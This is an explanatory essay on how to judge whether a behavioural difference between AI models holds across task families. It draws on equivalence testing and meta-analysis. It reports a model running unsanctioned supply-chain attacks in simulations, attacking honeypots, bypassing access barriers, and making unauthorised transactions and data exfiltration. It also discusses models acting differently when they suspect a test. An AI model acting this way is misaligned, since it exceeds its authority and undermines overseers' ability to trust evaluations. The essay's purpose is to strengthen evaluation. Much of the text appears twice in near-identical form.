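# When to reject the claim that a behavioural difference holds across task families in AI model evaluation

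## What the claim says and what could count against it

AI model evaluation measures how a model behaves on a prepared set of tasks, often to compare two conditions. An evaluator measures one behaviour, such as the rate of unsafe responses, under conditions that differ in only one respect, such as the model version, the prompt, or whether the model has a scaffold (software that gives a model tools and feeds the results back to it). The difference between the two measurements is a *behavioural contrast*. Evaluators measure contrasts on particular kinds of task, but people usually want to know something more general, such as whether the new version is safer. One kind of general answer is a *stability claim*, which states that a contrast keeps its sign, or stays within stated limits, in every kind of task on a named list. Which results should overturn such a claim depends on exactly what it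 asserts.

A case from September 2026 shows the difficulty. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra before its public release. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulated cybersecurity exercises at a higher rate than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2% of runs for Astra, 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5. These figures exclude lesser oversteps and count only completed supply-chain attacks, which reach a victim through software the victim relies on. The difference between Astra and Sol is 22.9 percentage points.

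OpenAI's own tests count against the claim that Astra exceeds its authority more often than Sol in general. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one test in which the company gave the models extremely hard hacking problems and planted a honeypot, a tempting second target in the test's own infrastructure that a well-behaved model should leave alone. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of cases and Astra in none. After meeting a barrier such as an access-denied error, Sol tried to get round it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. In simulated office work, the rate of misaligned outcomes was 18.8% for Sol and 3.4% for Astra.

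Neither set of results refutes the other. AISI and OpenAI used different tasks and scoring rules, and OpenAI was testing its own product, so the change of sign could come from the tasks, the instruments or both. Together, the results show that a difference measured on one set of tasks can't be assumed to hold in general. OpenAI likewise says its own honeypot result "provides limited evidence about other tasks".

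### Families, contrasts and margins

A *task family* is a group of test items that share a kind of task and a scoring rule. AISI's exercises and OpenAI's honeypot both involve hacking beyond the assigned target, but they are separate families because their scoring rules differ. The contrast between Astra and Sol is positive in one and negative in the other. An evaluator who may redraw the families after seeing the results can merge a family that contradicts the claim into a larger group that supports it. The claim should therefore list the families it covers.

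For family *f*, write the contrast as

*d_f* = (rate in the new condition) − (rate in the old condition),

in percentage points. Where the rate counts unsafe behaviour, a positive *d_f* means that the new condition is worse. With Sol as the old condition and Astra as the new, *d_f* is +22.9 in AISI's exercises and −55.4 on the honeypot.

Every measured contrast has sampling error, because another batch of runs would have given a slightly different number. The *standard error* is the typical size of that error. A 95% *confidence interval* is a range calculated from the data by a method that would capture the true contrast in 95% of many repetitions. For large samples, it extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

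Before seeing any data, the evaluator sets a *margin*, *m_f*, which is the largest departure they consider too small to matter in family *f*. This is a judgement about consequences and cannot be derived from statistics. A *safety-critical family* is one in which a change of behaviour could cause serious harm, so good results elsewhere cannot make up for a bad one there. Its margin will normally be tighter. An *exceedance* is a contrast that lies beyond its family's margin. It is confirmed when the whole confidence interval lies beyond the margin.

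### Four claims that sound alike

"The difference holds across tasks" can mean at least four things. OpenAI's office-work test helps distinguish them because OpenAI reports the results by kind of outcome for four models: Astra, Sol, and two models related to Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra. For now, we can treat each kind of outcome as a task family.

| Misaligned outcome (% of cases) | Luna | Terra | Sol | Astra | *d_f*, Astra minus Sol |
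|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transactions | 33.5 | 24.6 | 38.0 | 6.8 | −31.2 |
| Data exfiltration | 15.4 | 9.6 | 14.1 | 4.3 | −9.8 |
| Destructive action | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 0.0 | −2.9 |
| Service disruption | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −0.8 |
| Security weakening | 7.3 | 4.7 | 8.1 | 0.0 | −8.1 |
| Unauthorised external communication | 15.6 | 10.6 | 12.9 | 1.7 | −11.2 |
| Circumventing restrictions | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 | −0.4 |

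OpenAI gives no confidence intervals for these rates, so they can illustrate the four meanings without settling any of them.

**The average claim** is that the mean of the contrasts has a given sign or size. The plain mean of the seven is −9.2 points, while the overall rate of misaligned outcomes, which OpenAI reports as a single figure, falls by 15.4. Because such figures can differ, an average claim is incomplete without its weights. OpenAI also replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found that Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That average is weighted by what OpenAI's employees ask for, and OpenAI cautions against treating it as a direct measure of safety outside the company. Only the average can contradict an average claim, and to do so its confidence interval must lie entirely on the wrong side of zero or entirely outside the stated size.

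**The shared-sign claim** states that *d_f* has the same sign in every family. All seven contrasts in the table are negative, which fits the claim, although the largest is 78 times the smallest. A single family contradicts the claim if its whole interval lies on the other side of zero, but an estimate with the wrong sign is not enough. For example, OpenAI found that Astra generally improved on Sol in responding to harmful requests that contain images but scored worse on hateful content, and that this one reversal was not statistically significant. Such a result neither contradicts nor supports a shared sign.

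**The margin claim** is that every *d_f* lies within *m_f* of zero, or of some common value. People who write that a new prompt or scaffold "makes no difference" mean the version with zero. In the version with a common value, the difference is about the same size everywhere. The office-work figures fit this second version badly, since no single value is within 15 points of both −31.2 and −0.4. A margin claim is contradicted if even one family has a difference confirmed to lie outside the margin. Failing to find a difference is not enough to establish the claim. That requires an equivalence test, which is designed to show that a contrast lies inside the margin.

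**The ranking claim** is that the models come in the same order in every family. Astra is lowest in all seven rows, but Luna does better than Sol on unauthorised transactions and worse on data exfiltration, so the full order changes even though Astra's place does not. A confirmed swap of two models between two families contradicts the claim. With only two models, a ranking claim is equivalent to a shared-sign claim. With more, it is stricter about order, but it never specifies how far apart the models are.

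The same evidence can be compatible with one of these claims and contradict another. OpenAI writes that Astra "is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol". AISI's result is compatible with this statement if it describes an average over a broad mix of tasks. But if the statement means that the difference has the same sign in every task family on a list that includes AISI's exercises, it is false, provided that the interval around 22.9 points excludes zero.

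As a matter of logic, one counterexample refutes the claim that a difference holds in every family, however many other families agree. Only the mean itself can contradict a claim about the average. One deviant family moves an equally weighted mean of eight by one eighth of its own deviation, though if it is extreme enough it may push the mean past the threshold. The average claim is therefore hard to refute, but it is also rather uninformative about any particular family, including the dangerous ones. It gives no assurance about an untested family either. For that, the evaluator needs a prediction interval, which estimates where the contrast of a new, comparable family would fall.

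Claiming that a difference has the same sign across task families is more modest than claiming it has the same size, and some evidence suggests that the sign is also more reproducible. In *Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies*, Wu and Xiao (2026) studied how groups of language-model agents cooperate and gossip as the groups grow. In one test, the share of agents who gave to a partner they knew nothing about moved from roughly 0.6 to 0.93 within days, although the model's name had not changed. The main contrasts kept their direction. A bad report about the current partner still reduced giving, and the same report about a third party still had no detectable effect. Wu and Xiao add that this persistence has to be shown separately for each interface.

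### Blaming the instrument

Suppose that one family does come out on the wrong side. The evaluator need not give up the claim, because no test examines a claim alone. To derive a prediction from it the evaluator also assumes that the scoring is accurate, that the test items represent the family, that both models understood the instructions alike, and so on. Write *H* for the stability claim, *A₁* to *Aₙ* for these assumptions and *O* for the expected result. The reasoning has the form

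(*H* and *A₁* and … and *Aₙ*) implies *O*.

If *O* fails to appear, the evaluator can deduce only that some part of the bracket is false, not which part. Philosophers of science call this the Duhem–Quine problem, after Pierre Duhem, who raised it for physics, and W. V. O. Quine, who extended it to knowledge in general.

Such rescues are easy to make with the Astra results. AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation of its test, meaning that Astra may have noticed signs that its surroundings were simulated and acted differently as a result. Someone who believes that Astra is more restrained than Sol everywhere can say that Astra attacked because it knew that nothing was at stake. Someone who believes the opposite can dismiss OpenAI's honeypot result by saying that Astra behaved well because it recognised a trap. Both excuses are plausible, so an evaluator who is free to pick one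 after seeing the results can defend either position indefinitely.

Whether a result counts against the claim can also depend on how the instructions were worded. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that the behaviour fell substantially when AISI told Astra explicitly that anything not listed was out of scope, though Help Net Security notes that Astra still occasionally completed an attack. Whether the original wording was a defect of the test depends on what the claim covers. The first set of runs falls outside a claim about models under explicit instructions, but the high rate counts if the claim is about models as people actually instruct them, because vague wording is then part of the family. Both claims are reasonable, but the evaluator has to choose between them before the runs.

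Wu and Xiao face the same problem in their simulated societies. They point out that a changed result in a large run can have at least three origins: the social mechanism stopped reaching people, the agents ignored the information it delivered, or the change was an artifact of the measurement. A curve of the aggregate result doesn't show which of these occurred. They therefore fix a checklist of possible explanations before the run and record any explanation outside it as a failure of their method.

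They also give a good example of how far a failed prediction can be rescued. They had predicted that the population at which gossip stops working grows in direct proportion to the reach of each message times its lifetime, which means an exponent of 1. Their first design gave 0.245 and failed the test they had registered. They suspected that the agents' limited memory was cutting messages short, registered an amended design without the limit, and got 1.00. But the amendment also changed the threshold for counting a failure, so they acknowledge that the comparison does not prove the memory explanation. I think they can conclude only that the rule holds in the amended design, which is a weaker result than confirming the first prediction.

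## What the claim says and what could count against it

AI model evaluation measures how a model behaves on a prepared set of tasks. Evaluators often measure one behaviour, such as the rate of unsafe responses, under two conditions that are otherwise the same: two versions of a model, two prompts, or one model with and without a scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and feeds the results back to it). The difference between the two measurements is a *behavioural contrast*. Evaluators measure contrasts on particular kinds of task, but people usually want a more general answer, such as whether the new version is safer. One such answer is a *stability claim*, the claim that a contrast keeps its sign, or stays within stated limits, in every kind of task on a named list. Which results should overturn a stability claim depends on exactly what is being claimed.

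A case from September 2026 shows the difficulty. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra before its public release. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulated cybersecurity exercises at a higher rate than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports completed supply-chain attacks, which reach a victim through software the victim relies on, in 29.2% of runs for Astra, 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5. These figures exclude lesser oversteps. Astra's rate is 22.9 percentage points higher than Sol's.

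OpenAI's own tests are evidence against the claim that Astra exceeds its authority more often than Sol in general. One test, reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), gave the models extremely hard hacking problems and included a honeypot, a tempting second target in the test's own infrastructure that a well-behaved model should leave alone. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of cases and Astra in none. After meeting a barrier such as an access-denied error, Sol tried to get round it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. In simulated office work, the rate of misaligned outcomes was 18.8% for Sol and 3.4% for Astra.

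Neither set of results refutes the other. AISI and OpenAI used different tasks and scoring rules, and OpenAI was testing its own product, so the change of sign could come from the tasks, the instruments or both. But together the results show that a difference measured in one test can't be assumed to hold generally. OpenAI says its own honeypot test "provides limited evidence about other tasks".

### Families, contrasts and margins

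A *task family* is a group of test items that share a kind of task and a scoring rule. AISI's exercises and OpenAI's honeypot both involve hacking beyond the assigned target, but they are separate families because their scoring rules differ. The contrast between Astra and Sol is positive in one and negative in the other. The claim should list the families it covers, because an evaluator who may redraw them after seeing the results could merge a family that contradicts the claim into a larger group that supports it.

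For family *f*, write the contrast as

*d_f* = (rate in the new condition) − (rate in the old condition),

in percentage points. Where the rate counts unsafe behaviour, a positive *d_f* means that the new condition is worse. With Sol as the old condition and Astra as the new, *d_f* is +22.9 in AISI's exercises and −55.4 on the honeypot.

Every measured contrast has sampling error, because another batch of runs would have given a slightly different number. The *standard error* is the typical size of that error. A 95% *confidence interval* is a range calculated from the data by a method that, over many repetitions, would capture the true contrast 95% of the time. For large samples, it extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate.

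The *margin*, *m_f*, is the largest departure that the evaluator declares, before seeing any data, to be too small to matter in family *f*. Setting it requires a judgement about consequences, which statistics cannot supply. A *safety-critical family* is one in which a change of behaviour could cause serious harm, so good results in other families cannot make up for a bad one there. Its margin will normally be tighter. An *exceedance* is a result in which a family's contrast lies beyond its margin. It is confirmed when the whole confidence interval lies beyond the margin.

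### Four claims that sound alike

"The difference holds across tasks" can mean at least four things. OpenAI's office-work test helps distinguish them because OpenAI breaks down the results by kind of outcome for Astra, Sol, and Sol's sibling models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra. We can provisionally treat each kind of outcome as a task family.

| Misaligned outcome (%) | Luna | Terra | Sol | Astra | *d_f*, Astra minus Sol |
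|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transactions | 33.5 | 24.6 | 38.0 | 6.8 | −31.2 |
| Data exfiltration | 15.4 | 9.6 | 14.1 | 4.3 | −9.8 |
| Destructive action | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 0.0 | −2.9 |
| Service disruption | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −0.8 |
| Security weakening | 7.3 | 4.7 | 8.1 | 0.0 | −8.1 |
| Unauthorised external communication | 15.6 | 10.6 | 12.9 | 1.7 | −11.2 |
| Circumventing restrictions | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 | −0.4 |

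OpenAI gives no confidence intervals for these rates, so they can illustrate the four meanings without settling any of them.

An *average claim* states that the mean of the contrasts has a given sign or size. The plain mean of the seven contrasts is −9.2 points, while the overall rate of misaligned outcomes, which OpenAI reports as a single figure, falls by 15.4 points. An average claim is therefore incomplete without its weights. OpenAI also simulated Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as for Sol. That average reflects what OpenAI's employees ask for, and OpenAI cautions against treating it as a direct measure of safety outside the company. Only the average can contradict an average claim, and to do so its confidence interval must lie wholly on the wrong side of zero or wholly outside the stated size.

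A *shared-sign claim* is that *d_f* has the same sign in every family. All seven contrasts in the table are negative, so they fit the claim, although the largest is 78 times the smallest. A single family contradicts the claim if its whole interval lies on the other side of zero, but an estimate with the wrong sign is not enough. OpenAI found, for example, that Astra generally improved on Sol in handling harmful requests that contain images but scored worse on hateful content, and that this one reversal was not statistically significant. Such a result neither contradicts nor supports a shared sign.

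A *margin claim* is the claim that every *d_f* lies within *m_f* of zero, or of some common value. People mean the version with zero when they write that a new prompt or scaffold "makes no difference". In the version with a common value, the difference is about as large in every family. The office-work figures fit that version badly, since no single value comes within 15 points of both −31.2 and −0.4. A single family whose *d_f* is confirmed to lie outside the margin contradicts a margin claim. Establishing the claim takes an equivalence test, a procedure for showing that a contrast lies inside the margin; failing to find a difference is not enough.

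Finally, someone may mean only that the models come in the same order in every family, which is a *ranking claim*. Astra is lowest in all seven rows, but the full order changes because Luna does better than Sol on unauthorised transactions and worse on data exfiltration. A confirmed swap of two models between two families contradicts the claim. With only two models, a ranking claim amounts to a shared-sign claim.

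OpenAI writes that Astra "is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol". This is consistent with AISI's result if it describes an average over a broad mix of tasks. But if it means that the difference has the same direction in every task family on a list that includes AISI's exercises, it is false, provided that the interval around 22.9 points excludes zero.

One counterexample refutes the claim that a difference holds in every family, however many other families agree. A single deviant family refutes a claim about the average only if it moves the mean past the claim's threshold, and in an equally weighted mean of eight families it moves the mean by just one eighth of its own deviation. An average claim is therefore hard to refute and also rather uninformative about any particular family, including the dangerous ones. For a family that nobody has tested, the evaluator needs a prediction interval, which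 estimates where the contrast of a new, comparable family would fall.

Claiming that a difference has the same sign across task families is weaker than claiming it has the same size, and some evidence suggests that the sign is more reproducible. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies*, studied how groups of language-model agents cooperate and gossip as the groups grow. In one test, the rate at which agents gave to a partner they knew nothing about rose from roughly 0.6 to 0.93 within days, although the model name had not changed. The main contrasts kept their direction. A bad report about the current partner still reduced giving, and a report about a third party still made no detectable difference. Wu and Xiao add that researchers have to establish this again for each interface.

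### Blaming the instrument

Suppose that one family does come out on the wrong side. The evaluator need not give up the claim, because no test examines a claim alone. To derive a prediction from it the evaluator also assumes that the scoring is accurate, that the test items represent the family, that both models understood the instructions alike, and so on. Write *H* for the stability claim, *A₁* to *Aₙ* for these assumptions and *O* for the expected result. The reasoning has the form

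(*H* and *A₁* and … and *Aₙ*) implies *O*.

If *O* fails to appear, some part of the bracket is false, but logic alone cannot show which. Philosophers of science call this the Duhem–Quine problem, after Pierre Duhem, who raised it for physics, and W. V. O. Quine, who extended it to knowledge in general.

The Astra results allow such rescues in both directions. AISI says the main limitation of its test is that Astra may have noticed signs that its surroundings were simulated and acted differently as a result. Someone who believes that Astra is more restrained than Sol everywhere can argue that Astra attacked because it knew nothing was at stake. Someone who believes that Astra is less restrained everywhere can use the same idea to dismiss OpenAI's honeypot result, arguing that Astra behaved well because it recognised a trap. An evaluator who may choose either explanation after seeing the results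 can defend either position indefinitely.

When AISI told Astra explicitly that anything not listed was out of scope, the behaviour fell substantially, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, though Help Net Security notes that Astra still occasionally completed an attack. Whether the original wording was a defect of the test depends on the claim. If the claim concerns models under explicit instructions, the runs with the original wording fall outside it. If it concerns models as people actually instruct them, vague wording is part of the task family and the high rate in those runs counts. Both claims are reasonable, but the evaluator has to choose between them before the runs.

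Wu and Xiao meet the same difficulty in their simulated societies. They point out that a changed result in a large run can have at least three causes: the social mechanism stopped reaching the agents' decisions, the agents did not use the information it delivered, or the measurement method produced an apparent change. The aggregate curve alone does not show which one occurred. They address this by fixing a checklist of possible explanations before the run and recording any explanation not on the list as a failure of their method.

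Their own work includes an attempt to rescue a failed prediction. They had predicted that the population at which gossip stops working grows in direct proportion to each message's reach times its lifetime, which means an exponent of 1. Their first design gave 0.245 and failed the test they had registered. They suspected that the agents' limited memory was cutting messages short, so they registered an amended design without the limit and got 1.00. But the amendment also changed the threshold for counting a failure, so, as they acknowledge, the comparison does not prove the memory explanation. The result shows that the rule holds in the amended design, but it does not vindicate the original prediction.

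Before collecting data, the evaluator should list the acceptable reasons for discounting a family's result, each with a check that could show the reason is wrong. For example, "the grader misread the answers" is acceptable if two people will rescore a sample by hand. The check has to cover every family, including those that support the claim, because an evaluator who looks for scoring faults only in the families that don't will find them only there. If the check confirms the reason, the evaluator should exclude that family's result from the evidence rather than count it as a pass.

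### Four verdicts

A stability claim can end up with one of four verdicts.

- *Supported within scope*: the evidence could have contradicted the claim, in the families and conditions that it names, and instead met the standard that the evaluator had set.
- *Weakened*: the claim must shrink to fewer families or conditions, or people should hold it with less confidence.
- *Rejected*: a result contradicts the claim as worded, and no excuse on the list accounts for it.
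- *Untested*: the data could not have told a true claim from a false one. This covers a family that nobody ran and also an *inconclusive result*, whose interval includes values both inside the margin and beyond it.

Four conditions come up often enough to have a usual verdict, at least where the claim is about every family:

- A confirmed exceedance in a safety-critical family: rejected.
- Scores stuck at the bottom or top of the scale: untested in that family.
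- A response format, wording or scoring rule that the evaluator chose after seeing which one supported the claim: weakened, to that format alone.
- A failed replication, meaning a repeat that is precise enough to be informative and contradicts the claim by a rule stated beforehand: weakened, or rejected if the repeat kept to the conditions that the claim names.

In OpenAI's office-work test, all four models had a destructive-action rate of 0.0%, the bottom of the scale, when OpenAI gave them a written policy on when to stop and ask the user for confirmation. The measured difference between any two models was therefore zero, which does not show how they would differ on tasks more likely to lead to destructive actions.

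An evaluator whose claim has failed may propose a narrower one, such as "every family except the cyber exercises". That is a new claim, and it needs new data because it was chosen to exclude the failure already observed.

These verdicts apply to the claim, not to the model. The confirmation policy told the models, among other things, to pause before making purchases. With it, Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%, while its rate of service disruption barely changed, from 0.8% to 1.0%. It would be wrong to claim that the policy has the same effect across families, but a large effect on purchases is what it was meant to have. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes stability under trivial changes from consistency across larger ones, and similarly accepts that consistency may be undesirable where different contexts call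 for different attitudes to risk. However, without that consistency, behaviour in tests is a poorer guide to behaviour in new settings.

### A worked example

The calculations use an invented case. A developer puts a model into a new scaffold and wants to claim that this does not meaningfully change the rate of unsafe responses in any of eight task families. This is a margin claim around zero. The evaluator measures the rate with and without the scaffold in each family, and the difference in each family has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. Before the runs, the evaluator set the margin at 5 points for the seven ordinary families and 2 points for the eighth, which is safety-critical.

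| Family | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 (safety-critical) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *d_f* (points) | 0 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | +1 | +7 |
| *m_f* (points) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

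## Statistical theory: how an average can hide a broken family

The eight contrasts in the invented case add up to 8, so their mean is +1.0. Each has a standard error of 1.5, and averaging eight independent estimates divides that by √8, giving 0.53. A 90% confidence interval extends 1.645 standard errors either side of the mean, from about 0.1 to 1.9, which is within even the 2-point margin for the safety-critical family. On this evidence, the developer could write that the scaffold changes the average rate of unsafe responses by less than 2 points.

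In family 8, the safety-critical family, however, the measured rate rose by 7 points. The 90% interval is 7 ± 1.645 × 1.5, or about 4.5 to 9.5, and the 95% interval is about 4.1 to 9.9. Both lie above 2, so this is a confirmed exceedance and the stability claim fails, even though family 8 adds only 7/8 of a point to the mean.

Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, give a more extreme example of what a mean can hide. Meta-analysis combines the results of several studies, and the random-effects kind allows the true effect to differ between them. The three researchers took eight real trials of a treatment for critically ill patients, where the results agreed closely, and invented a second set of 80 studies where the results varied widely. Both sets gave the same mean and standard error, so a reader shown only the mean and its interval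 could not tell them apart. The larger number of studies in the second set offset the precision lost to their disagreement.

Averages can mislead in the same way when an evaluator uses them to set a safety threshold. *BOKBO* (Singh, Happi and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule that lets a simulated robot act only when a predictor rates the action safe enough, with the aim of keeping unsafe actions to 5% of those executed. The limit held in 94% of many random data splits for ten tasks taken together, but in only 71% for the worst task, which involved handling ketchup. When each task had its own threshold, the limit held in at least 93% of splits for every task.

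Several standard calculations apply to the developer's eight numbers. They give different answers because they address different questions.

| Question | Calculation | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Is the average change small? | Equivalence test on the mean | Yes, within 2 points |
| Is the change small in every listed family? | Equivalence test in each family; all must pass | Not shown: family 8 fails |
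| Is the change in family 8 too large? | Exceedance test | Yes: 4.5 to 9.5, against a margin of 2 |
| Do the families differ by more than sampling error? | Cochran's Q | Yes: 20.4 on 7 degrees of freedom |
| By how much do they differ? | τ (tau) | Standard deviation of about 2.1 points |
| Does the contrast reverse its sign? | Gail–Simon test | No evidence: 0.9, against a critical value of 9.3 |
| Where would a new, comparable family fall? | 95% prediction interval | About −4.5 to +6.5 |

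### Showing that a contrast is small

An ordinary significance test measures how surprising the data would be if the true difference were zero. If the data are not surprising, the difference may be small, or there may be too little data to detect it. People often overlook the second possibility. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of them based that claim on a non-significant result.

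An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the true contrast lies at or beyond the margin, and the data have to overturn that assumption on both sides. Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, set out the standard version while working at the US drug regulator, where the question was whether a generic drug reaches the bloodstream as the original does. For a contrast *d* with standard error SE and margin *m*, and with large samples, the evaluator concludes that the contrast is inside the margin only if

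(*d* + *m*)/SE ≥ 1.645 and (*m* − *d*)/SE ≥ 1.645.

The first inequality rules out a true contrast of −*m* or below, and the second rules out +*m* or above, each at the 5% level. Checking both is the same as checking that the whole 90% interval lies between −*m* and +*m*. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test cuts off 5% at one end. Berger and Hsu (1996), in *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests and equivalence confidence sets*, warn that a 5% equivalence test does not always match a 90% interval, so an evaluator with a less standard interval should run the two tests directly.

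In an ordinary family with a contrast of +1, the two ratios are 6/1.5 = 4.0 and 4/1.5 = 2.7, and the family passes. The families with contrasts of 0 and −1 also pass. In family 8, the second ratio is (2 − 7)/1.5 = −3.3, which fails by a wide margin.

Whatever the data showed, Family 8 could not have passed; it could only have produced an exceedance or an inconclusive result. With a standard error of 1.5 points, the 90% interval extends 2.5 points either side of the estimate, so even an estimated contrast of exactly zero would have given an interval of −2.5 to +2.5, which doesn't fit inside a 2-point margin. A pass requires a standard error below about 1.2 points (2/1.645), which the developer could have worked out before the first run.

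Schuirmann argued against an older practice, which he calls the power approach. An analyst tested for a difference and, if the test found none, declared equivalence as long as the study had an estimated 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the margin. Absurdly, this rule can accept an imprecise study and reject a more precise one with the same observed difference. Schuirmann takes a margin of 20 units and a small study with 10 degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of independent pieces of information behind the standard error). An observed difference of 10 then counts as equivalence if its standard error is 6, but not if it is 2, because the more precise study shows that the difference isn't zero. The equivalence test gives the opposite verdicts. Its 90% interval is about −1 to 21 for the imprecise study, which extends past the margin, and 6 to 14 for the precise one, which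 stays within it.

### Requiring every family to pass

An evaluator tests a claim about every family by running one equivalence test per family, and accepts the claim only if all of them pass. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. Roger Berger proposed tests of this general form in 1982, and Berger and Hsu later used the idea to unify equivalence testing, including problems in which two drugs must match on several measures at once.

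The all-must-pass rule doesn't need a correction for multiple testing, even with eight tests at the 5% level. If the claim is false, at least one family has a true contrast at or beyond its margin. That family passes its own test at most 5% of the time, so all eight families pass together at most 5% of the time. The chance of wrongly accepting the claim is therefore at most 5%, however many families there are and whether or not their errors are correlated.

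A search for exceedances is different, because a single alarm in any family is enough to reject the claim. Berger and Senn (2014), in *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn’s “Blood Simple” with a response by Senn*, distinguish the all-must-pass rule from the union-intersection method, which gives an overall error rate above 5% if each test runs at 5%. Rejecting on any one alarm is a union-intersection rule. The worst case for false alarms is when every true contrast is exactly at its margin, so that no family exceeds it. The probability that none of eight independent exceedance tests at 5% raises an alarm is then 0.95⁸ = 0.66, so the evaluator gets at least one false alarm 34% of the time. If the true contrast is zero and the margin is 5 points, a false alarm requires an estimate about five standard errors too high, which practically never happens.

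The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% equally among the eight tests. Each test then has a significance level of 0.625%, and an estimate must lie 2.5 standard errors beyond its margin instead of 1.645. Family 8's estimate lies (7 − 2)/1.5 = 3.3 standard errors beyond its margin, so it is still significantly beyond the margin after the correction.

### Measuring how much the families differ

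Neither procedure measures how much the families vary. *Cochran's Q* tests whether the contrasts are more spread out than sampling error would explain:

*Q* = Σ (*d_f* − *d̄*)² / SE_*f*²,

where *d̄* is the mean of the contrasts, weighted towards the more precise ones if the standard errors differ. In the example, the deviations from the mean of 1 are −1, 0, −2, 0, −1, −2, 0 and +6. Their squares add up to 46, and dividing by 1.5² = 2.25 gives *Q* = 20.4. The degrees of freedom are one fewer than the number of families, here 7. If all eight true contrasts were equal, *Q* would average 7 and would exceed 14.1 only 5% of the time. It would reach 20.4 about once in 200 repetitions.

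*Tau* (τ) is the standard deviation of the true contrasts, after removing sampling error. When all the standard errors are equal, its square is the variance of the observed contrasts minus the variance due to sampling:

τ² = 46/7 − 2.25 = 6.57 − 2.25 = 4.32,

so τ is about 2.1 points. Family 8 supplies 36 of the 46 units of squared deviation, so here τ mostly reflects one family's distance from the rest.

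A significant *Q* shows that the families differ, though perhaps by amounts too small to matter. A non-significant *Q* does not rule out a family that breaks the claim. Suppose family 8 had been at +5 instead of +7. Its 95% interval would be about 2.1 to 7.9, still entirely above the 2-point margin, but *Q* would fall to 11.3, well below the critical value of 14.1 (*p* = 0.12). An evaluator who pooled the families because *Q* was not significant would discard a result that was enough to reject the claim.

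When the variation is spread among all the families, *Q* is less likely to detect it with fewer families. Suppose the true contrasts follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so that about 18% of families lie more than 2 points from zero. If the standard error is also 1.5 points, *Q* would be significant 27% of the time with four families, 43% with eight and 85% with thirty. Higgins and colleagues consider exactly equal effects implausible in most fields, and recommend estimating the amount of variation instead of testing whether it exists.

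For a shared-sign claim, the variation that matters is a reversal of sign between families. Mitchell Gail and Richard Simon published a test for this in 1985. The test assumes that all the true contrasts lie on the same side of zero, without specifying which side. The evaluator computes (*d_f*/SE_*f*)² for each family, adds up the values separately for the positive and negative contrasts, and takes the smaller total. A large value is substantial evidence that there are true contrasts on both sides of zero. In the example, the positive contrasts give (1 + 1 + 1 + 49)/2.25 = 23.1 and the negative ones give (1 + 1)/2.25 = 0.9. The test statistic is therefore 0.9, which is below the 5% critical value of 9.3 for eight families.

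So the test correctly finds no reversal, because family 8 moves in the same direction as the average, only much further. The test therefore shouldn't be used to check a margin claim. A non-significant result also doesn't establish that all families share a sign, since such tests have poor power in typical situations, as Higgins and colleagues note. If only one family reverses, its contrast must lie √9.3 = 3.05 standard errors on the wrong side of zero, or about 4.6 points here, for the test to detect it. Higgins and colleagues also apply the test to 14 studies of mental flexibility in people with eating disorders. Only one study had a notably negative estimate, and the statistic was 2.56 against a critical value of 14.15. A single reversal is harder to detect when more families or studies agree, and in this example it would need to be almost 3.8 standard errors below zero.

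### Listed families and new ones

The mean of +1.0 can describe two different things. It may be the average over these eight families, which the developer chose and cares about individually. The list is then fixed, and the standard error of 0.53 is correct however much the families differ, because a repetition would use the same eight. Alternatively, the developer may want the average over a wider set of tasks, with the eight as a sample from it. Then another sample of families would have given another mean, and the standard error has to include that variation:

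SE(*d̄*) = √[(τ² + SE²)/*k*] = √(6.57/8) = 0.91,

where *k* is the number of families. Because τ is itself an estimate from only eight families, Higgins and colleagues replace the normal distribution with a *t* distribution on *k* − 2 degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails. For a 90% interval, the multiplier rises from 1.645 to 1.94, and the interval becomes −0.8 to +2.8. This no longer fits inside a 2-point margin. The pooled result therefore passed only as a statement about the eight listed families.

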